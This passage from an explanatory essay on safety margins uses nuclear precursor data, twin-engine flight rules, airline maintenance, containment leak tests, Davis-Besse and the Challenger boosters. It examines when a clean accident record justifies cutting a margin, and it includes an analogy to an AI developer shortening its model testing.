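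These are worst cases, and an assessor doesn't have to believe that failures cluster perfectly. But they show how much of her confidence depends on an assumption she can't check from the clean record. Salako and Zhao advise her to investigate reasons for success that look harmless, such as tests that were too easy or a checking procedure that missed failures. They also find that a few failures early in testing can eventually leave her more confident than a spotless record would, because a mix of failures and successes rules out perfect clustering.

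The AI developer with 40 clean releases faces the same difficulty. If it builds and tests all its models in similar ways, they may share a weakness that appears only in circumstances nobody has met yet. The 40 releases are then closer to one trial than to 40 as evidence about that weakness, and the zero-failure bound on the probability of failure after one clean trial is 95 per cent.

### Seven years without a lost-time injury

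On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and destroying the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The presidential commission that investigated noted in its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, that the crew had drilled for seven years without a lost-time incident.

A lost-time incident is an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. On a rig, most of these injuries come from falls, dropped loads and hands caught in machinery, and guardrails, gloves and careful habits help prevent them. A blowout happens when pressure in the rock overcomes the heavy drilling fluid and cement that hold it back. If lost-time incidents are equally likely on rigs with good and poor well control, then seven years without one are equally likely on both. An assessor should then not change her estimate of the blowout risk because of such a record, even if it lasted 70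 years.

In practice, injuries and well control are probably not completely separate. A crew that is careless about guardrails may also be careless about pressure readings, so a good injury record could be weak evidence of good well control. But better evidence was available. In March, the well had a "kick", an unplanned flow of oil or gas from the rock. On the day of the accident, the crew lowered the pressure in the well to check whether the cement was holding. Pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero, and the people in charge accepted a mistaken explanation.

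### How a record can count again

A safe record can sometimes show that a margin is too large, and the arguments above don't imply otherwise. As a defender of smaller margins could point out, no organisation could ever learn this if a hidden tail or an undetected correlation were always a sufficient reason to disregard the record. Thirty thousand clean trials are strong evidence against a fault that shows up once in 10,000, if the trials are independent. Weitzman also shows that once the possible damage has a fixed limit, enough data bring the estimate to its true value. In most real cases, though, the organisation needs more than the record to justify a smaller margin.

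A limit on severity is one such addition. If no loss can cost more than $1 million in the Pareto example, the true mean falls to about $6,000. The typical average of 100 losses is still about $5,000, so it now understates the mean by less than a fifth instead of more than half. Weitzman says the only legitimate way around his theorem is strong prior knowledge that limits total damage. Such a limit is often a safety margin itself, like the containment building around a reactor. An operator that relies on the building to justify fewer inspections cannot later cite its clean record as a reason to do without the building.

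With a physical model, engineers can use measurements from ordinary operation to predict failures that have never occurred. An engineer who knows how fast cracks grow can measure small ones and calculate when a wing would break. But models leave things out. Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a detailed risk model of the Space Shuttle would have shown before its 25th flight, which ended in the Challenger disaster. They compared this with a later model that took account of both Challenger and the loss of Columbia in 2003. Judged by the later model, the risk had been about five times higher than the earlier model would have shown, and before the 87th flight it was still about three times higher. Engineers had known before the accidents that cold could make the rubber seals in the boosters fail and that loose foam could damage the orbiter, but they had underestimated both dangers. Benjamin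 and colleagues therefore recommend adding a margin to the calculated risk.

Data on precursors, the early steps of an accident, can help because these steps happen far more often than the accident. Suppose a kick occurs in 1 drilling operation in 50, the crew misses 1 kick in 20, and the emergency valves fail on 1 missed kick in 100. The chance of a blowout is then 1 in 100,000 operations, which no single company could measure directly. But a company would see about 20 kicks in 1,000 operations, and it could test the valves as often as it liked. Multiplying the three figures is valid only if each applies once the earlier steps have gone wrong. Valves that pass 99 tests in 100 in calm conditions may fail much more often when the well is already flowing hard.

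Even when test results may be correlated, each clean test can add to an assessor's confidence if she has evidence that the system may contain no faults at all. Salako and Zhao consider a reactor protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70 per cent confident that it is free of faults. A faultless system passes every test, so a long clean record never becomes implausible, and each clean test adds to her confidence that the system meets the target of 1 in 10,000. If she assigns a 5 per cent probability to positive correlation between test results, their formula caps her confidence at about 93 per cent. More tests cannot raise it above that, because a faultless system and one with perfectly correlated results could produce the same clean record. The AI developer cannot easily make this argument. Salako and Zhao do not expect even the software of self-driving cars to be free of faults,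 because it relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task.

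## Does a record earned with the margin in place show what would happen without it?

When an organisation proposes to remove a safety margin, its safe record comes from operating with that margin in place. Whether the record still applies depends on why there were no accidents. The danger may never have arisen, or the margin may have stopped it.

Let d be the rate of demands on the margin per run, and let q be the chance that the margin fails when a demand comes. Accidents then occur at the rate

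d × q

With the margin in place, the accident rate is dq, where d is the rate of demands on the margin and q is the probability that the margin fails to handle a demand. A clean record is evidence that dq is small, but it doesn't show whether demands are rare or the margin nearly always works. Without the margin, every demand becomes an accident, so the accident rate rises from dq to d. In the formula for the best margin, ln(Lp/c), p is the probability that the danger arises, so it equals d.

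Suppose a machine has completed 10,000 runs without an accident, protected by a relief valve that fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and the operator wonders whether the valve is necessary. If the valve is never needed, a clean record is certain. If it is needed once in 200 runs, an accident happens once in 20,000 runs on average. The expected number of accidents so far is then 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. The clean record therefore favours the first case over the second by only 1.6 to 1. An assessor who began with even odds between the two should still put the probability of the second at 38 per cent.

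The machine has never had an accident, but if the operator removes the valve and the danger is real, about 50 will follow in the next 10,000 runs. There is a 38 per cent chance that the danger is real, so the expected number of accidents is 19.

By the zero-failure bound, dq could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean runs. With q at 1 in 100, d could then be as high as 3 in 100, which would mean 300 accidents in the next 10,000 runs without the valve. A better valve makes the clean record even weaker evidence about the danger. If the valve failed on only 1 demand in 1,000, the record would favour "no danger" by 1.05 to 1, and if it never failed, the record would be clean at any value of d.

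Many cuts weaken a margin without removing it, which raises q. If the operator services the valve less often and q rises from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, accidents become five times as frequent. The operator earned the clean record under the old servicing schedule, so it cannot show how much q will rise.

### Counting the demands

The operator could answer the question much faster by recording every time the valve opens to relieve a dangerous pressure. If such demands come once in 200 runs, there is an even chance of seeing one within 139 runs, and a single demand shows that the danger exists. The chance of an empty log is about 5 per cent after 600 runs and below 1 per cent after 1,000. The operator would need 100,000 runs without an accident to get evidence as strong as an empty log after 1,000 runs. The log is faster by a factor of 1/q, where q is the chance that the valve fails when needed,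 so it helps most when the valve is most reliable.

The AI developer with 40 clean releases can use its testers' log in the same way. If the testers found dangerous faults in three of the 40 models during weeks three to six, and a two-week test would have missed them, d is about 3 in 40 for the weeks the company wants to cut. With the shorter test, the company would have about a 4 per cent chance of completing its next 40 releases without a serious incident. An empty log would be encouraging but not conclusive, since 40 releases without a demand are compatible with a rate of 7.2 per cent.

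The use of some margins is much easier to log than the use of others. Inspectors write down the cracks they find, but a beam that has carried more than its expected load may look the same afterwards, so engineers need gauges to know that it used its spare strength. Other logs require judgement, such as whether a self-driving car would have crashed if the safety driver hadn't taken the wheel. If a log records only one demand in ten, it must stay empty for ten times as many runs to provide the same evidence, or 6,000 runs instead of 600 in the valve example.

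Even a complete log records only the demands that occur while the margin is in place, and removing the margin can change d. A maintenance crew may work more carefully because an inspector will check the result, in which case faults will become more common when inspections stop. People may also take more risks because they know a margin protects them, and d would then fall when it is removed. An organisation could test for either effect by first removing the margin at a few sites, if it can tolerate an accident there.

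### When a near miss is good news

A near miss in which the margin prevented an accident is evidence both that the hazard occurs and that the defence can work. Bier and Mosleh analysed this ambiguity with Bayesian methods in 1990. A simple version of the calculation shows when a near miss should raise the estimated risk and when it should lower it.

Suppose that an assessor's belief about d carries as much weight as a past demands, and that her belief about q carries as much weight as N trials of the margin. She treats the two beliefs as independent. A demand that the margin meets raises her estimate of d by a factor of (a + 1)/a and lowers her estimate of q by a factor of N/(N + 1). Her estimate of the accident rate is therefore multiplied by

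(a + 1)/a × N/(N + 1)

This is more than 1 when N is larger than a, and less than 1 when N is smaller. The near miss is bad news if she knew more about the margin than about the hazard, and good news if she knew more about the hazard.

A warehouse has had 50 fires in 50 years and has just installed an untried type of sprinkler. The assessor gives the sprinkler even odds of working, so she expects 0.5 serious fires a year, but she gives those odds only as much weight as evidence from two trials. A fire then starts and the sprinkler puts it out. Her estimate of the fire rate rises by 2 per cent, but her estimate of the chance that the sprinkler fails drops from a half to a third, so she now expects 0.34 serious fires a year.

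A chemical plant might be in the opposite position. Its staff have tested a relief valve 1,000 times, and it failed 10 times. They think a runaway reaction occurs in about 1 batch in 1,000, but this estimate carries only as much weight as one observed event. When a reaction runs away and the valve opens, the estimate of d, the rate of runaway reactions, doubles, while the estimate of q, the chance that the valve fails, hardly changes. The estimated accident rate therefore almost doubles, even though the valve worked as designed.

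In both cases, the near miss counts against removing the margin because it raises the estimate of d. The sprinkler's success is a reason to trust the sprinkler and therefore to keep it.

The calculation changes when luck prevented the accident. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, reserve the term near miss for good outcomes that depended on chance, as when gas leaks and nobody happens to be welding nearby. If a margin should have prevented the leak, the leak is a failure of that margin and should raise the estimates of both d and q. But according to *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American workplace health and safety association, people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and NASA's response to eroded seals before the Challenger disaster is a well-known example.

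### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used near misses to estimate the risk of reactor accidents since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme looks for events that could have been part of a chain leading to core damage. The law requires operators to report failures of safety functions and departures from their licence conditions. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, says compliance is virtually absolute because the NRC stations inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe.

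The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the agency estimates the chance that an event would have led to core damage. Reviewers first screen out about 85 per cent of the reports. For an event that needs a detailed analysis, an analyst adjusts a computer model of that plant's risks to match what happened. If a storm cut the outside power supply and one emergency generator failed, the analyst treats both failures as certain and leaves the other equipment with its ordinary chance of failing. The analyst also allows for repairs or other actions by the crew, then calculates the conditional core damage probability. This amounts to a separate value of q for each demand.

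Some reports describe broken equipment that nobody needed while it was broken. For these, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, and the event is a precursor if the increase is at least 1 in a million. In October 2024, a pressure-relief valve at South Texas Project Unit 1 failed to open from the control-room switch. Hunter (2025), in *Final ASP Analysis*, put the increase at 3 in a million, and the programme's annual report lists the fault as lasting a year. A clean accident record could not have revealed the broken valve, because equipment can stop working without causing an accident when nobody needs it.

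The probabilities vary enormously, as these precursors show:

| Precursor | What happened | Probability of core damage, or increase in it |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled the emergency core cooling | 4 in 10 |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | A relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open | 1 in 1,000 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Inspectors found damage to the reactor vessel's lid, along with possible faults in the emergency cooling | 6 in 1,000 |
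| South Texas 1, 2024 | A relief valve failed to open from the control room | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Eighteen months after the 1977 event, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted. The 2002 event at Davis-Besse is the most recent on the NRC's list of significant precursors, which are events with at least a 1 in 1,000 probability of leading to core damage.

The programme's first report, in 1982, covered about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. As Sattison recounts, analysts identified 169 precursors and estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 435 reactor-years. The precursors correctly showed that the risk was higher than the first modern risk assessment had predicted, but the estimate based on them was more than ten times the rate of core melts in the world's commercial reactors up to 2012. Improvements to plants after Three Mile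 Island may explain some of the gap. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses simulations to compare several ways of estimating an accident rate from precursors.

The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024. Operators filed 165 event reports that year, of which 24 passed the first screening and nine proved to be precursors. The tenth precursor came from an inspection. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. But two losses of outside power account for about 65 per cent of the risk from all 74 events, so the number of precursors is a poor guide to their combined risk.

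These low numbers don't show that plants could do without their margins, because the programme measures how close a plant came to core damage with its margins in place. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant failed and caught fire. The reactor shut down, and an emergency generator took over the power supply to one set of safety equipment. Hunter gives a probability of core damage of 6 in a million. The threshold for a precursor can be higher than 1 in a million when an event disturbs a running reactor. At Waterford it was 18 in a million, so the event does not count as a precursor. Anyone proposing to remove the generator would still need to count the Waterford event as a demand on it. They would also need to rerun the plant's model without the generator, because the precursor count cannot replace that calculation.

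The models have gaps too. The programme added earthquakes to all of them only in 2017, and as of 2024 most still left out fires inside the plant, floods inside the plant, or both. Analysts assess the missing hazards separately, often without calculating a number. The Browns Ferry fire has a higher probability than any later precursor on the NRC's list, so fire is especially important to model. Operators also do not usually have to report the failure of one backup when others remain, so many of the small failures that would help estimate q go unreported.

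Routine tests can provide only some of the evidence missing from a record earned with the margin in place, because, as *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out, a safety system's chance of failure generally differs between normal and accident conditions. Accident precursors are valuable partly because they show how several systems behave together when something has already gone wrong.

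### Margins that are never called on

Some margins guard against dangers that do not exist. AIHA compares a margin suspected of this to snapping your fingers to keep elephants away when there are none. If d is zero, the margin is wasted, even if it would work reliably against a real danger.

Sometimes an organisation can show what would happen without a safety margin before it has built up a long record. For example, sprinklers installed to protect a solvent store serve no purpose once the solvent is removed, provided nothing else there can burn. This follows from knowing what could cause a fire, and a long record would add little.

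Some evidence also suggests that the nuclear industry could relax certain requirements safely. The NRC allows plants to do so where a risk model shows that the effect is small. Hunter reports no sign that these risk-informed changes have together increased risk, and no statistically significant upward trend in any group of precursors. This is evidence against the view that every cut weakens safety, but 74 events are too few to rule out a modest increase. If the rate had risen by 20 per cent halfway through the decade, the expected counts for the two halves would be about 34 and 40, a difference that often arises by chance. Hunter also notes that 16 precursors in three years involved emergency diesel generators, which equals the highest number in the programme's history.

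Where there is no physical reason to rule out the danger, the organisation needs a log of runs in which the margin was never needed, and the log should be longer the more an accident would cost. Suppose a margin costs $1,000 per run, almost always works, and prevents a loss of $10 million when a demand occurs. It is worth its price if demands come more often than once in 10,000 runs. By the zero-failure bound, the organisation needs 30,000 runs without a demand to be 95 per cent confident that demands are rarer than that. If it had only an accident record, and the margin failed on 1 demand in 100, it would need 3 million runs without an accident.

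Keeping the margin for those 30,000 runs costs $30 million, three times the loss it guards against. The ratio is the same whatever the margin costs, because a cheaper margin has a lower break-even rate, which takes proportionately more runs to rule out. Arguably, 95 per cent confidence is too strict for a decision about money. If the operator estimated d with Laplace's rule instead, it could drop the margin after about 10,000 runs, having spent as much as one accident would cost. Good prior evidence that demands are rare would shorten the wait further.

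Operators can also share the cost by pooling their logs. If 100 operators face the same hazard, they can reach the stricter standard together with 300 runs each without a demand, at $300,000 per operator. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis of major accidents* (Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, 2014) proposes a related method, which uses data on near accidents to estimate the risk of major ones when direct data are scarce. But pooling can hide an operator that differs from the rest. If one of the 100 has a demand every 1,000 runs on average and the others have none, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 100 logs will show a demand after 300 runs.

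## When has cutting a margin on the strength of a record worked?

Keeping a margin takes money and time, and it can also create new dangers. On 5 May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed TriStar left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. Mechanics had fitted its three engines with chip detectors, small plugs that collect metal fragments from the oil to give early warning of wear, but had left off all the seals. The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, reported in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1984) that the crew shut down one engine and the other two then failed. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted an engine and returned to Miami. No one was hurt, but routine work on a device that protects engines had disabled all three on one flight.

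Other margins use extra fuel and working time. For decades American rules kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, so airlines crossed oceans in planes with three or four engines or took detours. A twin-engine Boeing 767 flying between Boston and Paris burned about 3.2 tonnes less fuel per hour than a three-engine TriStar. Nuclear plants had to test the whole containment building around each reactor for leaks about every three years. The test can delay a plant's restart and exposes staff to radiation. EPRI, a research institute that power companies fund, calls such tests costly, time-consuming and of limited benefit in reducing risk.

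Airlines have dropped many routine overhauls and flown twin-engine planes much farther from land, and American nuclear plants test their containments far less often. These cuts have all lasted well over a decade, and the evidence was strongest for dropping the overhauls.

### Overhauls that made little difference

Airlines once overhauled parts at fixed ages because they believed that more frequent overhauls meant fewer failures. Nowlan and Heap, both engineers at United Airlines, checked this belief against failures at the airline in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense.

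They plotted the chance that a part would fail in the next stretch of operation, given that it had survived to a certain age. A fixed-age overhaul can help only if that chance rises as the part gets older. According to Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns*, 89 per cent of the items had no wear-out age, and only 4 per cent followed the textbook "bathtub" curve, in which failures are common when a part is new, rare in middle age and common again once it wears out. In the most common pattern, which covered 68 per cent of items, the failure rate was highest when parts were new and then settled to a steady level.

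For parts like these, an overhaul can do harm. Suppose a part fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, except in the first 100 hours after an overhaul, when the rate is 5 in 10,000. After those first 100 hours, a part that mechanics leave alone averages 0.10 failures per 1,000 hours. Overhauling it every 1,000 hours brings back the riskier period each time and raises the average to 0.14, so the airline pays for work that increases failures by 40 per cent. STLE's *Sometimes less is better* reports that Nowlan and Heap found real cases in which preventive maintenance increased the failure rate.

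The savings in maintenance were large. The DC-8, an older airliner, had 339 items on fixed-time overhaul, whereas the larger DC-10 had seven. United spent more than 4 million labour hours on major structural inspections of the DC-8 before it could extend the interval between them to 20,000 flying hours, but needed only 66,000 labour hours to reach the same interval for the Boeing 747.

United had much better evidence than a safe record because it had data on failures. Airliners carry backups for most parts, so a pump or a generator can fail in service without causing an accident, and the airline could count enough failures at each age to plot how the failure rate changed over a part's life. The formula for the best margin assumes that every unit of margin removes some of the danger, but overhauling most of these parts removed none.

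About one item in nine did become more likely to fail with age, and the proportion may be higher elsewhere. Reliamag's *Rethinking Maintenance* warns that the 89 per cent figure is misleading when applied to every kind of equipment. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports a similar finding, that reliability had no relationship with the time between overhauls for most non-nuclear submarine systems. But engineers cannot plot failure rate against age for a part whose first failure would bring down an aircraft, because they have to prevent the failures that would supply the data.

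### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

The one-hour limit for twin-engine aircraft dates from the age of piston engines. ICAO's *EDTO Foundation* (2019), a training course from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes those engines as up to 100 times less reliable than modern jet engines. ICAO recommended a limit of 90 minutes in 1953, but most countries chose 60, measured at the speed an aircraft can maintain on one engine.

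The US Federal Aviation Administration relaxed the limit in steps. In 1977 it let some twin-engine planes in the Caribbean fly up to 75 minutes from an airport. It then allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988 under a scheme called ETOPS, for extended operations. In 2000 it added 207 minutes for some North Pacific flights, when weather or airport conditions ruled out the usual 180. A 2007 rule made longer limits possible. By 2014 the Boeing 787 was certified for 330 minutes and the Airbus A350 for 370, although most extended flights still stay within 180.

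The margin in this case is closeness to an airport. If one engine stops, the other has to keep running until the aircraft lands, and a longer limit gives it more time to fail. Let r be the chance per hour that an engine shuts down, and T the longest permitted flight to an airport, in hours. One of the two engines stops at a rate of 2r, and the other then fails before landing with a chance of at most about rT. If the failures are independent, the aircraft loses both engines at a rate per flight-hour of no more than about

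2r²T

Tripling the permitted distance triples this risk, but halving the shutdown rate cuts it to a quarter. Under the FAA's risk model, the rate had to be no more than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours before the agency would allow 180 minutes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* now sets a rate for each step. The last column below shows the formula's results for those rates.

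| Flight time to an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Loss of both engines, per billion flight-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, piston engines | about 0.1 at low power (ICAO report, 1953) | 20 |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 or less | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 or less | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 or less | 1.1 |

By this calculation, a jet five and a half hours from an airport is safer than a piston-engine twin one hour away. An aircraft whose rate is between 0.02 and 0.05 can fly 120 minutes from an airport only if its maker also lists corrective actions that would reduce the rate to 0.02.

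The FAA could measure r in a reasonable time. It normally asks for 250,000 engine-hours of service across all aircraft of one type with the same engine, which would produce about five shutdowns at the 180-minute rate. That gives only a rough estimate, since the true rate could easily be twice as high. But to show directly that double failures happen no more than 2.4 times per billion hours, the fleet would need to fly 1.25 billion hours without a double failure.

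In return for the longer distances, airlines had to add other protections. Trans World Airlines spent $2.6 million on each of its 767s to meet the 120-minute standard. An aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electrical power, and its cargo hold's fire suppression system must last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. An airline normally needs a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before flying 180-minute ones.

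Maintenance rules deal with faults that could stop both engines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* (2008) requires a check before every extended flight and continuous tracking of oil consumption. It also requires airlines to avoid working on the same critical system of both engines during one visit. If they can't, they must use two technicians, or one under the direct supervision of a second qualified person, and someone must then test the work. These precautions make a repeat of the Eastern mistake less likely.

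An airline whose engine shutdown rate exceeds a set limit (from 0.05 to 0.02, depending on how far it flies) must look for a common cause and report to the FAA within 30 days. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) explains that an airline will not lose its approval for a high rate alone, because one shutdown in a fleet of ten aircraft can push the rate above 0.01 for a year. But if the shutdowns have a common cause or result from a fault in the airline's programme, the agency may shorten the permitted distance or withdraw approval until the airline corrects the problem.

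In April 2018 the FAA restored part of the margin for some Boeing 787s after several failures of their Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. Pilots who lose one engine normally run the other at its maximum continuous thrust. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) warned that, under certain conditions, this could make compressor blades vibrate until they broke. The first failure would then make the second more likely, which violates the assumption of independence behind 2r²T. If high thrust made the second engine 50 times as likely to fail, the risk of losing both would also be 50 times as high. This would barely affect the ordinary shutdown rate, because engines seldom run at such high thrust for long.

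The order cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140 (AINonline, *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s*, 2018) and banned extended flights for some versions of the engine. The FAA later imposed limits on more versions (FAA, 2019). It acted before any of these aircraft lost both engines. But the decisive warning came from the manufacturer's study of the blades, and regulators relying only on the shutdown rate might have missed it.

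Extended flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the FAA had once thought the best achievable. Defense Daily calculated that at a rate of 0.01, an engine shuts down on about one eight-hour flight in 6,200. The FAA attributes the decline to design changes and maintenance that manufacturers introduced to stay within the ETOPS limits. Engines had been improving for decades before that, so the programme probably doesn't account for all of the decline.

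Sprogis (1990), in *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview*, asked why manufacturers had not put the better engines on new three- and four-engine aircraft, to gain both reliability and redundancy. The question is fair, because airlines used part of the improvement to make flights cheaper. ICAO says the ETOPS rules originally aimed to match the overall safety of modern three- and four-engine aircraft, which is a lower goal than Sprogis had in mind. However, extra engines give less protection than they seem to when one fault can stop them all, as the Eastern crew found.

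### Leak tests of reactor containments

A containment is the steel or concrete building meant to hold in radioactive material if the reactor core melts. It always leaks a little. According to the NRC, the limit is typically 0.1 per cent of the air inside per day for one common type of reactor and 1 per cent for the other. The test frequencies in Appendix J of 10 CFR 50, which took effect in 1973, were based on cautious engineering judgement.

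Until 1995, plants had to test the whole building three times in ten years. That year the NRC added Option B, which lets a plant with good results wait ten years between tests. A member of an NRC advisory committee later recalled that a plant had to do well in two successive tests first. Two passes are very little evidence about one building, since the zero-failure bound after two trials is 78 per cent. The case for the longer interval therefore depended on the history of the whole industry and on a calculation of risk.

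According to EPRI, Dey and Skobla (1995) found for the NRC, in *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program*, that intervals of up to 20 years between leak tests of the whole containment building would raise the risk imperceptibly. Plants also test the building's hatches, cable seals and valves separately. Those local tests had caught nearly all the leaks, and the few that only the whole-building test found were barely over the limit.

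An invented example shows why the added risk can be so small. Suppose a serious leak that only the whole-building test can find starts once in 1,000 reactor-years. On average it goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests, so the building has such a leak 0.17 per cent of the time with three tests in ten years, 0.5 per cent with one test in ten years, and 0.75 per cent with one in fifteen. The leak does serious harm only if the core melts while it is there. If the core melts once in 10,000 reactor-years, going from the shortest interval to the longest adds about 6 chances in 10 million per reactor-year of a melt during a leak. If 1 core melt in 10 would break the containment open anyway, those accidents happen at a rate of 100 in 10 million per reactor-year, and the extra leaks hardly affect the total.

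The result depends on leaks being rare and on core melts being no more likely when the containment building leaks. An operator who neglects the containment may also neglect the pumps, and then leaks and core melts would tend to occur together.

Around 2001, many operators began asking for one-time extensions of the test interval to 15 years, and *ILRT Type A Test Interval Optimization Methodology* (Haugh, Canavan and Gisclon, 2002) proposed extending it to 20. NEI (2007), the industry's association, gathered plants' leak-test results from 1995 to 2007 to support a revised guideline. In June 2008 the NRC completed its safety evaluation of that guideline, which allows intervals of up to 15 years. Operators therefore collected new results after the first cut before they obtained a general second one, which was smaller than first proposed.

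### The hole at Davis-Besse

The NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay an inspection without that kind of evidence. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the owner, FirstEnergy, to inspect the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, inspectors had already found cracked nozzles at every other American plant like Davis-Besse. The staff prepared an order to shut the reactor by 31 December. FirstEnergy argued that the reactor could run safely until a refuelling stop at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order, and the plant ran until 16 February 2002.

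On 5 March, workers repairing cracks in a nozzle found a cavity in the vessel's lid, where leaking acidic cooling water had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* puts the cavity's area at about 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, still contained it.

The missing evidence was a direct examination of the nozzles and the steel around them. Years of normal running could not replace it, because a reactor runs much the same with a corroded lid as with a sound one until the lining bursts. Evidence from other plants suggested danger. Six shared the basic design, and if all six had cracks, Laplace's rule gives a 7 in 8 chance that the next plant has them too. The NRC had a probabilistic risk assessment for Davis-Besse, which the US Congress's audit office later analysed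 (GAO, 2004). But without an examination of the lid, any such calculation had to assume the steel's condition.

The delay lasted less than seven weeks, and most of the steel had probably corroded away before it began. An inspection in December might have found a slightly smaller hole, though perhaps only by the same luck, because the order was about cracks in the nozzles, not corrosion of the lid. The more serious failure was that earlier inspections had missed the corrosion. Still, FirstEnergy was asking to postpone the only inspection that could have shown whether it was safe to wait.

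### Have the other cuts succeeded, or only not failed yet?

A search for successful cuts will find the ones that have not ended in disaster, so these cases provide little evidence of how often cutting a margin works, and each needs its own test.

The change in airline maintenance succeeded. If parts had begun to fail more often without overhauls, airlines would have seen the increase in their failure counts long before it caused many accidents, and could have brought the overhauls back.

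ETOPS is partly proven. Shutdown rates fell, and airlines have enough engine-hours to be confident of it. The accident record adds much less evidence. Avionews' *Boeing 777 fleet reaches 1 million flights under extended operations rules* reports Boeing's estimate of a million such flights by the 777. If those flights averaged eight hours at a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, they would have included about 160 shutdowns. With a 180-minute limit, the formula predicts only 0.005 losses of both engines. Even if the true risk were 50 times higher, there would be a 79 per cent chance of seeing none in a million flights.

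Faults that stop both engines for the same reason are more worrying. In August 2001 a twin lost all its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic and landed without power. The FAA said in its 2007 rule that this flight and a twin that ran out of fuel over North America in 1983 were both extremely lucky to land safely. Airlines had probably made fewer than six million extended flights by August 2001. At the 180-minute shutdown rate, the formula predicts at most one loss of both engines in about 50 million such flights. One event is weak evidence, but it suggests that shared faults matter more than the independent failures the formula counts. The distance to an airport matters for these faults too, since the 2001 flight reached a runway only because one was within gliding range. The FAA responded by requiring new designs to warn the crew while they still have enough fuel to divert.

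The longer leak-test intervals are the least proven. No American reactor has melted its core since 1979, so no accident has depended on a containment tested at the longer intervals. The later leak tests are the only direct check, and at one test every 15 years, a hundred reactors produce about 7 whole-building results a year, down from about 30. At the leak rate in the invented example, the industry would find about one serious leak every ten years on either schedule. If ageing doubled that rate, it would find about two. But even at the original rate, two or more would turn up by chance in about a quarter of decades, so the industry could take a long time to notice that its containments were getting worse.

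## Why did repeated success mislead NASA, and does it mislead people generally?

NASA had several signs of trouble within five years, whereas an industry that tests each containment once in 15 years may wait decades for one. Recovery ships brought back the booster rockets from 23 of the first 24 Space Shuttle flights, and engineers found heat damage to the seals in the boosters' main joints on seven of those flights. All 24 crews returned safely, but on the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, one of these joints leaked burning gas, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

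### From a faulty joint to an accepted risk

Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol shipped to Florida in segments. Workers there connected each booster's segments at three "field joints". Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint, with putty in front to shield them from the heat. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring into the gap and seal it. The second ring was a backup, and hot gas was not supposed to damage either one.

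The shuttle booster's design resembled that of the Titan rocket, whose success may have made the engineers confident from the start, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center. Tests of large solid rockets were expensive, so the engineers ran fewer of them. They also scheduled firings of the whole motor before they had finished pressure-testing the joint. A 1977 test showed that pressure made the steel walls bulge, which opened the joint slightly when it should have closed. The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, part of the official investigation, says that Thiokol did not accept the implications of the early tests and that NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable.

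Hot gas first damaged a field-joint O-ring on the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, eroding about a fifth of its thickness, but the Shuttle kept flying. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the seals as "Criticality 1" because it no longer trusted the second ring to seal once the joint had opened. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* defines Criticality 1 as a point of failure without backup that could cause loss of life or of the vehicle. In March 1983 NASA issued a waiver that allowed flights to continue.

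In 1983 NASA introduced lighter boosters with thinner steel walls, and then a version that burned at higher pressure to give more thrust. Both changes let the Shuttle carry heavier cargo, but they also put more strain on a joint that already opened too far.

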